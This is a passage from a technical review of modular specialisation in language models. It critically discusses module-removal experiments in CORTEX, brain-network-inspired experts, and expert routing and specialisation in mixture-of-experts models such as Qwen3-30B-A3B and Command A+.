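The researchers removed a module by subtracting its share of every group's weights. For example, if the mathematics module had a share of 0.8 in a group, removing it left each of the group's weights at a fifth of its original value. The table shows the average increase in loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

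| Model | CORTEX: own domain | CORTEX: other domains | Random shares: own domain | Random shares: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 0.190 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.166 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

In Qwen3 8B, removing a module raised perplexity by about 17% in its own domain and 1% in the others. This is a much cleaner separation between skills than any in the ordinary 7-billion-parameter models. But the average loss rose only from 1.730 to 1.886, slightly above the 1.868 that ordinary training achieved with nothing removed. The modules therefore hold roughly what CORTEX adds over ordinary training in each domain, while most of what the domain needs is elsewhere in the model.

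In a further control, the researchers shuffled the shares among the heads or neuron blocks within each projection and removed weights of the same total size. In Qwen3 8B, the difference between the damage to a module's own domain and the average damage to other domains fell from 0.145 to 0.043. About 70% of the selectivity thus depended on the exact heads and neuron blocks, which a network of whole projections, like the one for Llama 2, does not distinguish.

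Two of the artificial tasks combine simpler ones. One looks up two values and adds them, and the other reverses a key before looking it up. If these tasks relied on the modules for reversing, adding and looking up, removing those modules should harm them too. But removing a module did little damage to other tasks on average. Even if all of that damage fell on the four pairs where one task contains the other, and no task improved, it would come to only 0.048 per pair, a quarter of the damage to a module's own task. The model may perform the steps that tasks have in common in its shared module, or it may have learned them more than once.

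Without the shared module, the small model's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.6%, and the specialised modules became less selective for all six tasks. Having a module for what the domains have in common seems to have made the rest easier to separate.

One of the study's other measures is less reliable. Meng and colleagues calculate how much knowing the module reveals about the domain, with a maximum score of 1.79 for six domains. CORTEX scored 1.46 in the small model, but random shares scored 1.39. Random shares drawn as the paper describes would usually spread each group over several modules, so they should score no more than about 0.5. Either the control or the measure probably differs from its description, so the removal results are better evidence.

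### Four experts based on brain networks

CORTEX keeps the dense design, whereas AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, built the modules into the architecture. AlKhamissi and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026. They started from five small models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters and made four copies of every layer, including its attention stage. Each copy is an "expert" named after the function of a human brain network:

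- The language expert corresponds to the brain's language network.
- The logic expert corresponds to the multiple demand network, which responds to difficult problems.
- The social expert corresponds to the theory of mind network.
- The world expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active during memory recall and imagination.

A small network called a router sends each token to one expert in each layer. The researchers first used GPT-4o to assign each phrase in 3,055 worked answers to an expert, and trained each expert on its phrases. Next, they froze the experts and trained only the router on the same answers. Finally, they trained everything on 939,000 general examples without expert labels. The experts still divided the work afterward, although nothing in this last stage required them to remain different.

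The table compares this model with two controls trained on the same data. The "unguided experts" control has the same four-expert design but lacks the labelled first stages. Scores are percentages.

| Base model | Version | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Unguided experts | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 | 22.2 |
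| Llama 3.2 1B | Brain-inspired experts | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unguided experts | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Brain-inspired experts | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 | 39.4 |

According to the abstract, the model matches or outperforms comparable baselines. This fairly describes the comparison with unguided experts, but the brain-inspired 3B model averaged about 2 points less than the ordinary one, despite having roughly four times as many layer weights. The four-expert design lowered the average score, and guidance recovered only part of that loss.

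Removing the logic expert sharply lowered scores on both mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. This is half of a double dissociation, which would also require the opposite result on a test of social reasoning. Removing the language expert lowered scores on nearly every test, so it works more like a shared module than a specialised one. Early layers sent most tokens to the language expert, and later layers sent more tokens to the other three.

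The researchers knew where the experts were, so they could also test the method they had earlier used to look for specialised units in Llama 2 7B and similar models. The contrast between hard and easy problems correctly picked out the logic expert. The contrast between sentences and made-up words found the language expert in early layers but tended to pick out the world expert in later ones. The theory of mind contrast was poor at finding the social expert, which may partly explain its mixed results in ordinary models.

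Even with labelled training, the experts did not always specialise. When the researchers copied only the feedforward stages and let the experts share attention, the experts still specialised as intended in Llama 3.2 1B, but not in Llama 3.2 3B or the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2.

### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

Experts that share attention are the standard design in mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feedforward stage with many smaller ones. For each token, a router scores all the experts in the layer and uses only the best few. If $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $r_i$ is the weight the router gives it, the stage adds

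$$m = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{chosen}} r_i\,E_i(x)$$

Designers use the mixture-of-experts method to reduce the computation needed to run large models. They don't assign each expert a speciality, and training often includes a penalty for using the experts unevenly.

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, studied four such models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE, which has about 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. They measured an expert's specialisation as

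$$\Delta = \text{share of tokens using it in special text} - \text{share using it in general English text}$$

An expert that processes 45% of tokens in mathematics problems and 10% of those in general text has a $\Delta$ of 0.35. The researchers called an expert multilingual if its $\Delta$ was above the threshold for any of 12 other languages. At thresholds of 0.3 or higher, no expert in any of the four models was both multilingual and specialised for mathematics or medicine.

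They take this as convincing evidence that language and tasks are separate, but a high threshold leaves few experts that could overlap. In GPT-OSS, a threshold of 0.3 selected only nine mathematics experts in the middle layers. If one in 20 experts there were multilingual, nine chosen at random would include no multilingual experts 63% of the time. Finding no overlap in four models is stronger evidence than finding none in one, but the study doesn't report how much overlap to expect by chance.

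In the middle layers, models route other languages much as they route English. When Bandarkar and colleagues made the routers in these layers favour the experts used for English mathematics or medicine problems, scores in other languages rose slightly. This is better evidence that languages share experts than the similar routing alone.

| Model | Mathematics: before (%) | Mathematics: after (%) | Medicine: before (%) | Medicine: after (%) |
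|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4 | 78.0 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9 | 71.5 | 63.8 | 64.5 |

Favouring the same kind of experts in other layers, or favouring multilingual experts, lowered scores. This suggests that the same task experts can work for several languages. The researchers adjusted the threshold and strength separately for each model, so some of the gain may come from settings that happened to work on these questions.

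### Topics, tokens or small operations

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) concludes that most experts perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. It rejects both sides of an earlier disagreement about whether experts specialise in broad topics, such as biology, or respond mainly to particular tokens. Herbst, Wermter and Lee labelled hundreds of experts, using one language model to describe the texts in which an expert contributed most and another to test the description on new text. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets is active mainly in technical documents, so a researcher who classified experts by topic could mistake it for a mathematics expert.

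Herbst and colleagues also compared OLMoE with OLMo 7B, a dense model from the same family. For 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of code, they tested how well a single neuron could indicate the concept's presence. OLMoE's best neurons did clearly better, even though the two models have about the same total number of parameters. They credit this to sparse routing. But they report the best expert for each concept, and OLMoE has many experts in every layer, so it had more chances of a high score. They also tested each expert only on tokens that its router had sent there, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

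Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, disabled experts in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters, to measure what it loses without them, which labels and routing counts don't show. They used routing to choose 16 experts for each of six kinds of text, and recorded their predictions before disabling any. To count as a module, a set had to raise the loss on its own kind of text more than random sets of 16 experts did when disabled, and raise the loss on any other kind by no more than a third as much. The table shows the increase in loss.

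| Experts disabled | Own text | Upper range for random sets | Worst effect on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general knowledge) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General knowledge | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Only the Arabic set still passed after Salomone and colleagues allowed for measurement uncertainty. The mathematics set passed on averages alone, but disabling it lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics problems and 11 points on a broad academic test. Although both figures come from small samples, they suggest that a module can look selective when tested on text prediction and much less selective when tested on problem solving.

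The test compared languages only with other languages, and skills only with other skills, so it does not show whether the model can do mathematics without the Arabic experts. Salomone and colleagues compared routing for languages and tasks in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The sets of most-used experts had a Jaccard index of 0.19, which means they shared about a third of their experts. Bandarkar and colleagues used a stricter definition and found no overlap in the same model. As in the 46-task study, a looser definition gives more sharing.

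Widely shared experts can also be dispensable. Disabling up to 32 of the experts that Command A+ used most across different kinds of text lowered its score on the broad academic test by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse.

### Were the modules there before training?

Of all these models, the CORTEX version of Qwen3 8B is closest to an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. It has the usual dense design, and its domains separated well, though training took about a fifth longer. A dense model of this size can therefore hold specialised modules without getting worse at predicting text. The brain-inspired 3B model did lose accuracy, so the drawbacks depend on the method.

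But CORTEX weakens other domains' influence on a group as soon as it starts to specialise, so it could create a separation that ordinary training would not. Meng and colleagues compared their modules only with random and shuffled ones. They could test whether the modules already existed by calculating the same gradient scores in an ordinarily trained Qwen3 8B, sorting its groups into modules without changing the training, and removing each module in turn. Ordinary training would have produced the modules by itself if the damage were as selective as in CORTEX, while CORTEX would have created them if the damage were no more selective than with random shares.
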